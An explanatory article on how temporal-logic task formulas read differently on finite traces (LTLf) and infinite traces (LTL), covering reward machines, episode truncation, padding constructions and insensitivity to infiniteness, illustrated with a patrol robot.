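# Finite-trace and infinite-trace readings of temporal-logic task formulas, and what goes wrong when they are mixed

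## What are LTL, LTLf and a reward machine?

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for stating how a system should behave over time, such as that something must eventually happen, that something must always hold, or that one event must follow another. Its formulas describe runs that never end. A variant, LTLf (the "f" is for "finite"), uses the same symbols to describe runs that do end. Researchers who train robots and software agents write tasks in both. They often turn the formula into a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress through the task and gives reward along the way. Because the two logics share the same symbols, a formula written in one can later be interpreted in the other without any change to its text.

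### Propositions, traces and operators

The example here is a robot that patrols a building. A proposition is a statement about the robot or its surroundings that is either true or false at a given step. The example uses five: *A* (the robot is in room A), *B* (the robot is in room B), *lamp* (its lamp is on), *alarm* (an alarm goes off) and *reset* (the robot resets an alarm). The rooms do not overlap, so *A* and *B* are never true at the same step.

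A trace is a run in these terms: a sequence of sets, one set per step, each containing exactly the propositions that are true at that step. The robot's run might begin

{A, lamp}, {lamp}, {alarm, lamp}, {B, lamp}, …

At the second step the robot is in neither room, perhaps in a corridor. The trace does not record its speed or battery level because none of the five propositions describes them, so no formula over these propositions can constrain them.

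Formulas combine propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and four temporal operators. A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and it is true of the whole trace when it is true at the first step.

- G p, "always": p is true now and at every later step.
- F p, "eventually": p is true now or at some later step.
- X p, "next": p is true at the step right after this one.
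- p U q, "until": q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step from now until just before that one.

Many papers write G as □, F as ◇ and X as ○. In the run above, X lamp is true at the first step. F B is also true there, because the robot reaches room B at the fourth step. (¬B) U alarm is true there too, because the alarm goes off at the third step and the robot has not been in room B before then.

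Operators can nest, and most interesting tasks need them to. Suppose the robot's owner gives it four instructions.

| Instruction | Formula | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep visiting room A" | GF A | At every step, the robot is in A then or at some later step |
| "Keep visiting A and B" | GF A ∧ GF B | The same for A, and the same for B |
| "Keep the lamp on" | G lamp | At every step, the lamp is on |
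| "Answer every alarm" | G(alarm → F reset) | At every step, if an alarm goes off, a reset comes then or at some later step |

The right-hand column leaves open which steps there are. "Every step" and "some later step" range over the steps of an endless run in LTL and of a run with a last step in LTLf.

### The origin of the two logics

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted a logic of tenses to proving computer programs correct. He observed that the classical approach had dealt only with programs that have a distinct beginning and end, for which a proof of correctness is a proof about the output. For operating systems, however, "halting is rather an abnormal situation", so there is no final output to check and correctness has to be a property of the run itself. One of his central examples is responsiveness, which means that whenever a request arrives, the system eventually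 grants it. This has the form G(p → F q), as does the robot's fourth instruction.

Pnueli's paper defines only the operators F and G, though LTL as used today also includes X and U. He meant his framework to cover halting programs as well. But when he turned to finite-state systems and a procedure for deciding whether they are responsive, he assumed for simplicity that they have no halting states or deadlocks, so all their runs are infinite. Today, "LTL" without further comment normally means the logic of infinite traces.

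Many tasks do end, though. Researchers in automated planning and business-process modelling were already writing LTL formulas about finite sequences of actions before 2013. That year, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi named one such variant LTLf and worked out its properties. They remarked that AI researchers had written very little about the differences between finite and infinite traces.

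LTLf has the same syntax as LTL but defines truth slightly differently. A finite trace has at least one step and therefore a last one, and every step that an operator refers to must lie within the trace. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, gives both sets of definitions side by side, and the finite versions differ from the infinite ones by a bound on the step number. On an infinite trace, p U q requires a step j at which q is true, with p true at every step before j. On a finite trace whose last step is N, it also requires j ≤ N.

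De Giacomo and Vardi's informal explanation of "until" swaps p and q, though their formal definition is correct. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, a follow-up by De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, has them in the right order.

### Automata and what "accepting" means

To check a formula step by step, software usually converts it into an automaton. An automaton has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and arrows between them. It reads the trace one set of propositions at a time, following an arrow at each step. Some states are marked as accepting, and what this means depends on the type of automaton.

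A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, reads finite traces. "Deterministic" means that each state and input lead to exactly one next state, so each trace produces exactly one path. The DFA accepts the trace if this path ends in an accepting state. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) relies on the known result that every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. The conversion takes double exponential time in the worst case, but working tools exist. Some DFAs have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, a DFA with two states can check whether a trace has an even number of steps, which De Giacomo and Vardi list among the properties that no LTLf formula can express.

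LTL formulas can be translated into Büchi automata, which read infinite traces. An infinite path has no final state, so a Büchi automaton accepts a trace if some path for that trace visits accepting states infinitely often. One trace can produce several paths because the automaton may have several arrows from a state for the same input.

A turnstile, for example, can be modelled as an automaton with two states, locked and unlocked, where unlocked is accepting. A coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. The same diagram can be read as a DFA or a Büchi automaton. The DFA accepts the log of a day's coins and pushes if the turnstile is unlocked at closing time. The Büchi automaton accepts an infinite log if the turnstile is unlocked at infinitely many steps, however often it is locked in between.

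### Episodes and reward machines

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. An episode is a single run, from when the software resets the environment to a starting state until the run stops.

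An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. That is not enough for a task such as "bring coffee to the office", where the agent should be rewarded for reaching the office only if it fetched the coffee first. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed the reward machine for such tasks. It is a finite-state machine that reads propositions and outputs rewards on its transitions, whereas a DFA accepts or rejects the whole trace.

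*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a longer treatment by the same group, defines a reward machine by five components: a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of terminal states, a function that gives the next state for each state and set of true propositions, and a function that gives the reward. In the simple version, this last function returns a number; in the general version, it returns a reward function to use for that step. A separate labelling function connects the machine to the environment by determining which propositions are true after each action.

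In their coffee task, the agent moves around a small office plan. The machine stays in its initial state until the agent picks up coffee, then moves to a second state. When the agent then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and moves to a terminal state. If the agent steps on a decoration at any point, the machine moves to a terminal state and gives no reward. The agent chooses its actions based on both the environment state and the machine state, so the machine state serves as its memory of its progress. The same office plan has four marked rooms, and one of the machines for it in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) describes a patrol through A, B, C and D, which is similar to the patrol robot's task.

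The episode ends when the machine reaches a terminal state. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a designer who wants a never-ending task can leave the set of terminal states empty. Other definitions differ. The reward machine of Camacho and colleagues has no terminal states. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a system in which general-purpose AI models write the machines, a set of final states defines when the task is complete. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a machine may have an accepting state and a rejecting state, and the episode ends as soon as the machine reaches either. "Accepting" means something different in a DFA, where a path may pass through an accepting state and leave it again.

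Episodes also end for reasons unrelated to the task. In theory an agent can often act forever, but every experiment has to stop. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), which describes a widely compatible software interface for reinforcement learning, therefore distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination occurs when the agent reaches a state that ends the episode, typically through success or failure at the task. Truncation occurs when the experimenter stops an episode that could have continued, typically because of a time limit.

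The distinction matters because many learning algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward the agent can still expect from there. After termination, the algorithm sets the remaining value to zero because there is no more reward to collect. After truncation, it uses an estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to earn. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent loses nothing by crossing the line on course for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash happens. If the finish is a truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, more safely and with somewhat less reward in the laps that count. OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, did not clearly separate the two signals. Newer libraries such as *Jaxnasium* (2026) return a separate flag for each.

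### From an instruction to a policy

A person or a language model translates an English instruction into a formula, and a compiler turns the formula into an automaton. Another program attaches rewards to the automaton, which makes it a reward machine, and a learning algorithm trains a policy on those rewards.

Different groups work on different steps. *CEDAR* (2026) points to a line of research on the first step, translating instructions into temporal logic. This research typically takes a vocabulary of propositions as given and works with pairs of sentences and formulas. Camacho and colleagues cover the middle steps, converting a formula into a DFA and the DFA into a reward machine. One of their own sentence-formula pairs, set in a game world inspired by Minecraft, translates "Always avoid zombies" as G ¬near_zombie. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*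 (2026) takes the infinite-trace route, using the transitions of a Büchi automaton to break an LTL instruction into a sequence of simpler conditions for the policy to meet. Parac and colleagues skip the temporal-logic formula and have a language model write the propositions and the reward machine directly from a task description, while a second model judges from images which propositions are true.

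Neither the formula nor the automaton, reward machine or policy built from it has to record which logic the task's author had in mind. The string "GF A" is a correct formula in both LTL and LTLf. Readers in 2020 could not rely on notation to tell the two apart, because the finite-trace logics had no common syntax. *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (Favorito, 2020) proposed one for this reason. An automaton consists of states, arrows and accepting marks. A careful tool also stores the acceptance condition, but the turnstile shows that the states and arrows do not determine it. None of a reward machine's five components names a logic, and a policy is only a rule for choosing actions.

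The environment's terminated and truncated flags do not supply the missing information either, because a truncated episode leaves a finite trace, just as a terminated one does, even if the task was meant to go on forever. All of this follows from the definitions, which do not show how often the information is missing in practice.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* lists well-defined semantics as one advantage of formal instructions over English ones. LTL and LTLf both have well-defined semantics, but a formula such as GF A has a definite meaning only once the writer specifies which of the two logics it belongs to.

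## How does each operator read the end of an episode?

The steps of an episode's finite trace are numbered from 0 to n. LTL and LTLf treat statements about a single step the same way, and "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" have their usual meanings in both. The two logics differ only where an operator refers to other steps. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) defines the operators for both kinds of trace. The table restates these definitions operator by operator, including a second version of "next" called weak next, written WX.

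| Formula | True at step i of an infinite trace if | True at step i of a finite trace if | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X p | p is true at i + 1 | i < n, and p is true at i + 1 | i < n |
| WX p | p is true at i + 1 | i = n, or p is true at i + 1 | i = n |
| F p | p is true at some j ≥ i | p is true at some j with i ≤ j ≤ n | j ≤ n |
| G p | p is true at every j ≥ i | p is true at every j with i ≤ j ≤ n | j ≤ n |
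| p U q | q is true at some j ≥ i, and p at every step from i to j − 1 | q is true at some j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and p at every step from i to j − 1 | j ≤ n |

For F and U, the bound j ≤ n means that the awaited event has to occur by step n. The same bound makes G easier to satisfy, because p has to be true only through step n, so a finite trace can satisfy G p whatever happens afterwards.

The two versions of "next" differ at the last step, n, because no step follows it. There, strong next (X p) is false and weak next (WX p) is true, whatever p is. At every earlier step, and everywhere on an infinite trace, the two mean the same thing.

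Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, writes these clauses for reinforcement-learning episodes of a fixed length and calls the condition i < n "the one place finiteness bites". F and G have bounds of their own in the table, but they also inherit the boundary from "next", because each can be unfolded one step at a time:

F p = p ∨ X F p

G p = p ∧ WX G p

F p is true now if p is true now or if there is a next step at which F p is true. G p is true now if p is true now and, if there is a next step, G p is true there. At the last step, n, there is no next step, so X F p is false and WX G p is true, and both F p and G p reduce to p. De Giacomo and colleagues use these unfoldings to build an automaton directly from an LTLf formula.

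The unfolding of F needs strong next (X), and that of G needs weak next (WX). If a programmer unfolds G with strong next by mistake, G p is false at the last step n, hence at n − 1, and so on back to the start, so the program rejects every finite trace. By the same reasoning, unfolding F with weak next makes the program accept every finite trace, including those in which p never happens. On infinite traces neither mistake matters, because X and WX are equivalent.

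### The last step and the two versions of "next"

LTLf can describe its own last step. Let "true" stand for a formula that holds at every step. X true then means only that a next step exists, so its negation holds exactly where none does:

last = ¬X true

De Giacomo and Vardi define *last* this way and note that in LTL the same formula is always false, since an infinite trace always has a next step. Weak next can then be defined using *last*, with WX p as short for X p ∨ last. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) introduces it this way.

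In LTL, a negation can move freely past X. "It is not the case that a is true at the next step" and "at the next step, a is not true" are equivalent, because there is always exactly one next step and a is either true or false at it. In LTLf the equivalence still holds at every step before n. At step n, X a is false, so ¬X a is true, but X ¬a is false too, because it also needs a next step. Two other equivalences hold at every step of a finite trace:

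¬X a = WX ¬a

¬WX a = X ¬a

Negation therefore turns strong next into weak next and vice versa. *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) states the same fact in terms of duals. The dual of X is X itself in LTL but weak next in LTLf.

Suppose the patrol robot's owner adds the rule "never be in room B right after an alarm". This could be written as G(alarm → ¬X B) or G(alarm → X ¬B), which are equivalent on infinite traces. On the finite trace {A}, {alarm}, the first formula is true because there is no next step in which the robot is in B. The second is false because it requires a next step, and the trace ends at the alarm. The second formula therefore also forbids episodes from ending on an alarm, a restriction that is not in the owner's rule.

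The notation can also confuse readers, because software does not always use plain X for strong next. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (Jacobs, Pérez and Schlehuber-Caissier, 2023) describes a file format for problems in which a program computes a controller from a formula. In this format, plain X means weak next on finite traces, and X[!] means strong next. *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics*, part of the documentation for Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, follows the same convention.

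In *Issue in translation from LTLf*, Marco Faella reported an apparent bug in Spot's conversion of LTLf formulas into LTL. The conversion adds a proposition, *alive*, which is true until the finite trace ends. Faella expected X p to become "at the next step, the trace is alive and p is true", but Spot produced "at the next step, the trace is no longer alive or p is true". Alexandre Duret-Lutz replied that both translations are right, the first for strong next and the second for weak next. A writer who specifies LTLf therefore also has to specify which "next" X stands for.

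### Why GF and FG collapse on finite traces

In LTL, GF a means that a is true infinitely often, and FG a means that a is true forever from some step on. On a finite trace, both mean that a is true at the last step. This follows from the definitions of F and G alone.

1. Suppose GF a is true of the trace. Then F a is true at every step, including step n. The only step from n up to n is n itself, so a is true at step n.
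2. Suppose instead that a is true at step n. From any step i, step n is then a step at or after i at which a is true, so F a is true at i. This works for every i, so GF a is true.
3. Suppose FG a is true. Then there is a step j such that a is true at every step from j to n. Step n is one of them, so a is true at step n.
4. Suppose again that a is true at step n. Then G a is true at step n, since no later step exists to contradict it, and so FG a is true.

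GF a, FG a and "a at the last step" therefore have the same truth value on every finite trace. De Giacomo and Vardi write their common meaning as F(last ∧ a) and conclude that directly nesting F and G is not meaningful in LTLf. Putting more F's or G's in front of either formula also changes nothing, because whether a is true at the last step does not depend on the step where the formula is evaluated.

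On infinite traces the argument fails because there is no final step n. If the robot alternates between rooms A and B forever, GF A is true because the robot always returns to A, but FG A is false because it never stays there permanently. F(last ∧ A) is also false, as is every LTL formula that requires *last* to be true at some step.

Weinhuber and colleagues work with LTLf+, a logic that shows how GF a and FG a differ on infinite traces. It applies an LTLf formula to the prefixes of an infinite trace, which are the finite traces consisting of its first step, its first two steps and so on. If the formula means "a is true at the last step", the infinite trace satisfies GF a when infinitely many prefixes satisfy the formula, and FG a when all but finitely many do. On a single finite trace, GF a and FG a are equivalent because both mean that a is true at the last step.

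### The patrol robot's four instructions

The table evaluates the four instructions from the patrol example on five finite traces and four endless runs. Every value follows from the clauses above.

| Trace | GF A | GF A ∧ GF B | G lamp | G(alarm → F reset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Finite (LTLf)* | | | | |
| {A, lamp} | true | false | true | true |
| {A, lamp}, {B, lamp} | false | false | true | true |
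| {A, lamp}, {B, lamp}, {A, lamp} | true | false | true | true |
| {B, lamp}, {alarm, lamp}, {A} | true | false | false | false |
| {B, lamp}, {alarm, lamp}, {A, lamp, reset} | true | false | true | true |
| *Endless (LTL)* | | | | |
| {A, lamp}, {B, lamp}, repeated forever | true | true | true | true |
| {A, lamp} once, then {B, lamp} forever | false | false | true | true |
| {A, lamp}, {B, lamp} 500 times, then {A}, {B} forever | true | true | false | true |
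| {alarm, lamp} once, then {A, lamp}, {B, lamp} forever | true | true | true | false |

In LTLf, GF A ("keep visiting room A") means only that the trace ends in room A. An endless patrol that alternates between A and B, starting in A, satisfies GF A in LTL. If someone stops the patrol early and applies LTLf, the result depends on the room where the robot stopped, so the formula is true after one step, false after two, and true again after three. A robot that starts in A and then stays in B forever does not satisfy GF A in LTL, but its first step alone satisfies the formula in LTLf.

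On finite traces, GF A ∧ GF B ("keep visiting A and B") requires the robot to be in both rooms at the last step. The rooms do not overlap, so no finite trace of this robot can satisfy the formula. A program that checks satisfiability without the floor plan will still report that the formula is satisfiable, because a trace ending in {A, B} satisfies it. The program can detect the conflict only after someone adds the constraint that the robot is never in both rooms at once, G ¬(A ∧ B).

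G lamp stays closest to its LTL meaning. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief et al., 2026), which describes a system that uses language models to translate English into LTLf, paraphrases G p as "p always holds" in LTL and as "p always holds during the trace" in LTLf. A robot that patrols with its lamp on for 1,000 steps and then switches it off for good violates G lamp in LTL. But if the episode ends within those 1,000 steps, its finite trace satisfies G lamp in LTLf.

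"Answer every alarm" also nests F inside G, but with an "if … then" between them, and it does not collapse. De Giacomo and Vardi single out this pattern as keeping an interesting meaning on finite traces. Under LTL the robot may take any finite time to reset an alarm, but under LTLf it must do so before the episode ends, so an alarm at the last step needs a reset at that same step.

Sometimes the deadline is the point. Greenman and colleagues describe a philosopher with a bowl of ice cream who, if she wants to eat, has to do so before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, the LTLf formula is G(w → F e), where w means that she wants to eat and e that she is eating. LTL needs a new proposition m, "the ice cream has melted", and a formula that builds the end into the endless trace:

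¬m ∧ F m ∧ G(m → G m) ∧ G(m ∨ (w → F(e ∧ ¬m)))

### Two formulas that no finite trace satisfies

GF A ∧ GF B needed help from the floor plan to become impossible. De Giacomo and colleagues give a formula that LTL can satisfy and LTLf cannot, without any outside facts:

F a ∧ G(a → F b) ∧ G(b → F a) ∧ G(¬a ∨ ¬b)

Consider a formula with four conditions: a happens at some point, every a has a b at the same step or later, every b has an a at the same step or later, and a and b never happen together. The endless trace {a}, {b}, {a}, {b}, … satisfies all four. If a and b stand for being in rooms A and B, the formula is equivalent in LTL to "keep visiting A and B" plus the condition that the rooms are disjoint. Each visit to one room requires a later visit to the other, so another visit is always still required.

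Suppose some finite trace satisfies the formula. F a requires a to be true at some step, so there is a last step i at which a or b is true. If a is true at i, then b must be true at i or later. Neither is true after i, so b must be true at i. If b is true at i, then a must be true there for the same reason. In both cases a and b are true together, which G(¬a ∨ ¬b) forbids. This argument doesn't apply to the endless trace, because it has no last step at which a or b is true.

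All four parts of the formula are needed for the contradiction. Without F a, a single step with nothing true satisfies the rest. Without G(a → F b), the trace {a} satisfies the rest; without G(b → F a), the trace {a}, {b} does; and without G(¬a ∨ ¬b), the trace {a, b} does. Checking any three parts together would therefore not reveal the problem. The automaton that De Giacomo and colleagues draw for the full formula on finite traces accepts nothing, while the Büchi automaton for the same formula loops as a and b alternate.

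Saha and colleagues give an example that turns on "next". With the robot's lamp as the proposition, their formula makes the lamp blink:

lamp ∧ G(lamp → X ¬lamp ∧ XX lamp)

A task formula can require a lamp to be on at step 0 and, whenever it is on, to be off one step later and on again two steps later. In LTL, exactly one pattern satisfies this formula, with the lamp on at even-numbered steps and off at odd-numbered ones. In LTLf, no trace satisfies it. Because the lamp must be on at step 0, a finite trace would have a last step at which it is on, but strong next requires it to be on again two steps later.

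Weak next removes the demand for further steps:

lamp ∧ G(lamp → WX ¬lamp ∧ WX WX lamp)

A third version keeps strong next for the "off" step and uses weak next for the return to "on":

lamp ∧ G(lamp → X ¬lamp ∧ WX WX lamp)

| Lamp at each step | Strong next throughout | Weak next throughout | Strong for "off", weak for "on again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | false | true | false |
| on, off | false | true | true |
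| on, off, on | false | true | false |
| on, off, on, off | false | true | true |
| on, on | false | false | false |
| on, off, off | false | false | false |
| off | false | false | false |

With weak next throughout, the formula accepts the blinking pattern cut off at any point and rejects any other pattern. In the trace "on, off", the lamp is on at step 0 and off at step 1, as WX ¬lamp requires. WX WX lamp is true at step 0 because the trace ends at step 1. In "on, off, off", the lamp is off at step 2, so WX WX lamp is false at step 0. The mixed version accepts only complete on-off cycles, because strong next requires another step whenever the lamp is on.

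The right repair depends on the instruction. Greenman and colleagues asked people for a formula describing a blue light that is on at the first step, off at the second, and keeps alternating. They count the all-weak formula as wrong because the prompt presupposes a second step and the formula accepts a one-step trace. Adding X true to the all-weak formula excludes that trace without excluding any longer ones. The repairs make no difference in LTL, where X true always holds and the three versions of the blinking formula are equivalent.

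## When do the two readings agree?

Much of the early work on finite traces reused methods and tools built for infinite ones. In 2006 van der Aalst and Pesic, who studied business processes, proposed adding an invisible activity that marks the end of a process and then repeats forever. This makes the finite trace infinite, so an ordinary LTL tool can evaluate the original formula on it. De Giacomo and colleagues judged the idea appealing but "unfortunately incorrect in general", and they identified the formulas for which it works correctly, which they call insensitive to infiniteness.

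### The "end" padding and the translation f

The construction uses a fresh proposition, *end*, that does not occur in the formula. After the last step of the finite trace come endlessly many steps at which *end* is true and every other proposition is false. The trace {alarm, lamp}, {reset, lamp} becomes

{alarm, lamp}, {reset, lamp}, {end}, {end}, {end}, …

Three LTL conditions describe traces of this shape:

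- F end: the end comes at some point.
- G(end → X end): once it has come, it stays.
- G(end → ¬a), for every other proposition a: nothing else is true after the end.

A formula is insensitive to infiniteness if, for every finite trace, its LTLf value on that trace equals its LTL value on the padded trace.

De Giacomo and colleagues test whether a formula has this property by comparing it with a translation, f(φ), that refers explicitly to the end of the trace.

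| LTLf formula | Translation into LTL | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | Propositions stay as they are |
| ¬φ | ¬f(φ) | Negation stays outside |
| φ ∧ ψ | f(φ) ∧ f(ψ) | Each part has its own translation |
| X φ | X(f(φ) ∧ ¬end) | The next step must belong to the original trace |
| WX φ | X(f(φ) ∨ end) | The end excuses a missing next step |
| F φ | F(f(φ) ∧ ¬end) | The awaited event must come before the end |
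| G φ | G(f(φ) ∨ end) | The requirement lapses at the end |
| φ U ψ | f(φ) U (f(ψ) ∧ ¬end) | ψ must come before the end |

The clauses for X and WX are the two translations from the exchange about Spot, with ¬end in place of *alive*. By induction on the structure of φ, a finite trace satisfies φ in LTLf exactly when its padding satisfies f(φ) in LTL. φ itself therefore keeps its LTLf truth value on the padding only if it agrees with f(φ) there. Their Theorem 4 states that φ is insensitive if and only if the three conditions on *end* imply φ ↔ f(φ) on every infinite trace. This implication is an ordinary LTL formula, so any tool that decides LTL validity can test for insensitivity.

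The printed conditions have a small gap because they admit a trace on which *end* is true from the first step. This trace would be the padding of an empty trace, which LTLf does not allow. F true is true on this trace, but its translation, F(true ∧ ¬end), is false. The test therefore classes F true as sensitive, even though it is true on every finite trace and on every padding. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022), which extends the theory to a richer logic, closes the gap by also requiring *end* to be false at the first step.

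### The test on four formulas

**G ¬p** translates to G(¬p ∨ end). Before the end, *end* is false, so both formulas require ¬p. After the end, p is false, so both requirements are met. The formulas agree on every padded trace, so G ¬p is insensitive.

The formula G p is sensitive. Its translation, G(p ∨ end), is true on the padding of the one-step trace {p}, but G p is false there because p is false from the second step on. G p is false on every padded trace, even when p holds at every step of the original finite trace.

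**X ¬p** translates to X(¬p ∧ ¬end). The two formulas differ on a one-step trace where nothing is true. The padding after that step is {end}, where p is false, so X ¬p is true on the padded trace. The translation is false because the next step is past the end of the original trace. X ¬p is therefore sensitive, although the two formulas agree on all longer traces.

GF p translates to G(F(p ∧ ¬end) ∨ end). On the padding of {p}, the translation is true, because F(p ∧ ¬end) is true at the first step and *end* is true at all later ones. GF p itself is false on this trace, because p is false after the first step. GF p is therefore sensitive, and like G p it is false on every padded trace.

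A formula is insensitive if adding steps with every proposition false after the end of the trace cannot change whether the formula holds. Such steps cannot make F p true or violate G ¬p, so both formulas are insensitive. They do violate G p and make F ¬p true, so those two are sensitive. "Answer every alarm", G(alarm → F reset), is insensitive because no alarm goes off and no late reset arrives after the end. "Keep the lamp on" and "keep visiting room A" are sensitive.

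Negating an insensitive formula, or joining two with "and", gives another insensitive formula, so "or" and "if … then" also preserve insensitivity. Temporal operators do not always preserve it. A formula without temporal operators is insensitive because it depends only on the first step, which padding does not change. So p and ¬p are insensitive, but G p and F ¬p are sensitive.

### Process patterns and planning constraints

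The language DECLARE describes business processes through constraints on the order of tasks, assuming that exactly one task happens at each step and that the process ends. De Giacomo and colleagues list 18 of its standard patterns. "Response", for example, is G(a → F b), which means that every a has a b after it. "Precedence" is ¬b W a, where W is "weak until", a version of U that is also satisfied if a never comes and ¬b holds throughout. They ran the test with NuSMV, an automatic checker for LTL formulas, and reported that all but one of the patterns are insensitive, with or without the one-task assumption. Because the patterns are about tasks, and no task happens after the end, padding usually doesn't change their values.

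The exception is negation chain succession, which says that b may not come directly after a. Written as G(a → X ¬b), it has the same fault as the robot's rule against being in room B right after an alarm, because it also forbids a finite trace from ending with a, which the pattern's informal description allows. It is therefore false on the finite trace {a} but true on the padding, where b is false at the step after a. The version with weak next, G(a → WX ¬b), is true on both and is insensitive.

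In the paper, this pattern has "if and only if" where the formulas above have "if … then", which makes the paper's own example fail. G(a ≡ X ¬b) is false on every padded trace because a is false and X ¬b is true throughout the padding. The proposed repair also fails, because the one-step trace {a} satisfies G(a ≡ WX ¬b) but its padding does not. Only the "if … then" version matches the pattern's description and supports the conclusion.

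The definitions also contradict the reported result for two other patterns. Alternate precedence requires a fresh a before every b, and its printed formula is

(¬b W a) ∧ G(b → X(¬b W a))

The formula is false on the finite trace {a}, {b}, because the process ends with b and strong next fails. It is true on the padded trace because no further b occurs. Alternate succession contains the same clause and differs on the same trace. As printed, then, 15 of the 18 patterns are insensitive, and weak next repairs these two as well. The mistake may lie in the input to NuSMV. The one example the paper prints puts ¬end outside the "next", where it applies to the current step, whereas f puts it inside. If alternate precedence was encoded in the same way, NuSMV could not have detected the difference.

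A similar slip affects formulas that describe the effects of actions. Suppose that pressing a switch turns the lamp on if it was off:

G(X press → (¬lamp → X lamp))

This version applies only where there is a next step with a press, and De Giacomo and colleagues prove that all formulas guarded in this way are insensitive. They treat it as equivalent to G(¬lamp → X(press → lamp)). The two are equivalent in LTL, but in LTLf the second is false whenever the trace ends with the lamp off, because X requires a next step, so it also needs weak next.

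Their other main case is PDDL 3.0, a standard language for planning problems. Its trajectory constraints specify when a goal formula (a condition on facts about the world) must hold, such as "always", "sometime" or "within n steps". De Giacomo and colleagues call a goal formula guarded if it can be true only when at least one fact is true. A guarded formula therefore becomes false as soon as the padding starts. They state that every trajectory constraint except "always" is insensitive when its goal formulas are guarded.

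The two readings can disagree on negated goals. "Sometime the lamp is off", F ¬lamp, is false on the finite trace {lamp} but true once the trace is padded with states in which every fact is false. A modeller can avoid this by adding a guard, a fact that is true throughout the plan, and requiring it in every goal formula. No such guard helps with "always", because a condition that requires the guard fails in the padding.

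The constraint "at end" is a second exception if we read its printed definition, last ∧ φ, literally. The one-step trace {A} satisfies last ∧ A in LTLf, but *last* is false everywhere on an infinite trace, so no infinite padding of {A} satisfies the formula.

### Repeating the last step instead

Planning usually assumes that only the plan's own actions change the world, so if the lamp is on when a plan ends, it stays on. Many planners therefore pad a finite trace by repeating its last step forever. *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (Bauer and Haslum, 2010) analyses this convention. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, repeating the last step fits propositions that describe states, while the "end" padding fits propositions that stand for actions. The patrol robot has both kinds, since being in a room is a state and resetting an alarm is an action.

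Repeating the last step forever preserves G p. If p is true throughout the finite trace, it is true at the last step and at every copy of it. GF p also keeps its LTLf value, because under both readings it is true exactly when p is true at the last step. Bauer and Haslum prove that the same holds for every formula that contains neither X nor WX. Only "until" needs care, because the awaited event might first occur after the end of the original trace. Every later step has the same state and the same future as the last one, so an event that occurs later also occurs at the last step.

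Formulas with "next" can have different values under the two readings because padding adds steps after the end of the trace, where LTLf has none. The table compares LTLf values with LTL values under each padding and gives a one-step trace wherever the two differ. The trace { } has one step, at which nothing is true.

| Formula | Endless "end" steps | Last step repeated |
|---|---|---|
| F p | agree | agree |
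| F ¬p | differ on {p} | agree |
| G p | differ on {p} | agree |
| GF p | differ on {p} | agree |
| X p | agree | differ on {p} |
| X ¬p | differ on { } | differ on { } |
| WX ¬p | agree | differ on {p} |

Neither padding is safer for all formulas. A team that switches from one to the other to rescue G p may break X p.

Repeating the last step has one convenience for people who rewrite formulas: any two formulas that are equivalent in LTL remain equivalent under this convention, since it only restricts attention to some of the infinite traces. An LTL tool can be limited to those traces with a single extra condition, which requires that from some step on every proposition keeps its value forever:

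F(the conjunction, over every proposition a, of (a → G a) ∧ (¬a → G ¬a))

Restricting LTL to traces whose last step repeats forever also makes some formulas equivalent that are not equivalent in general. For example, FG(p ∨ q) and FG p ∨ FG q agree on every such trace, but a run that alternates between p and q forever satisfies only the first.

### Good and bad prefixes

Each padding extends the finite trace with one particular future. Verification researchers often consider all possible futures instead. A finite trace is a good prefix for a formula if every infinite continuation of it satisfies the formula in LTL, and a bad prefix if no continuation does. For example, any trace that contains a reset is a good prefix for F reset, and any trace in which the lamp goes out is a bad prefix for G lamp.

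*Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* describes two families of formulas that guarantee such prefixes in one direction. Both allow negation only directly before propositions.

- Co-safe formulas combine propositions using "and", "or", X and U, which also gives F. Every infinite trace that satisfies a co-safe formula has a good prefix.
- Safe formulas use "release" (R) instead of U. The formula p R q requires q up to and including the first step at which p is true, or forever if p never is; G is a special case. Every infinite trace that violates a safe formula has a bad prefix.

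The guarantee holds in only one direction. No finite trace can prove F reset false, because a reset may still come, or prove G lamp true, because the lamp may still go out. Some formulas belong to both families, so a finite trace can prove them true or false. For example, two steps are enough to decide X p.

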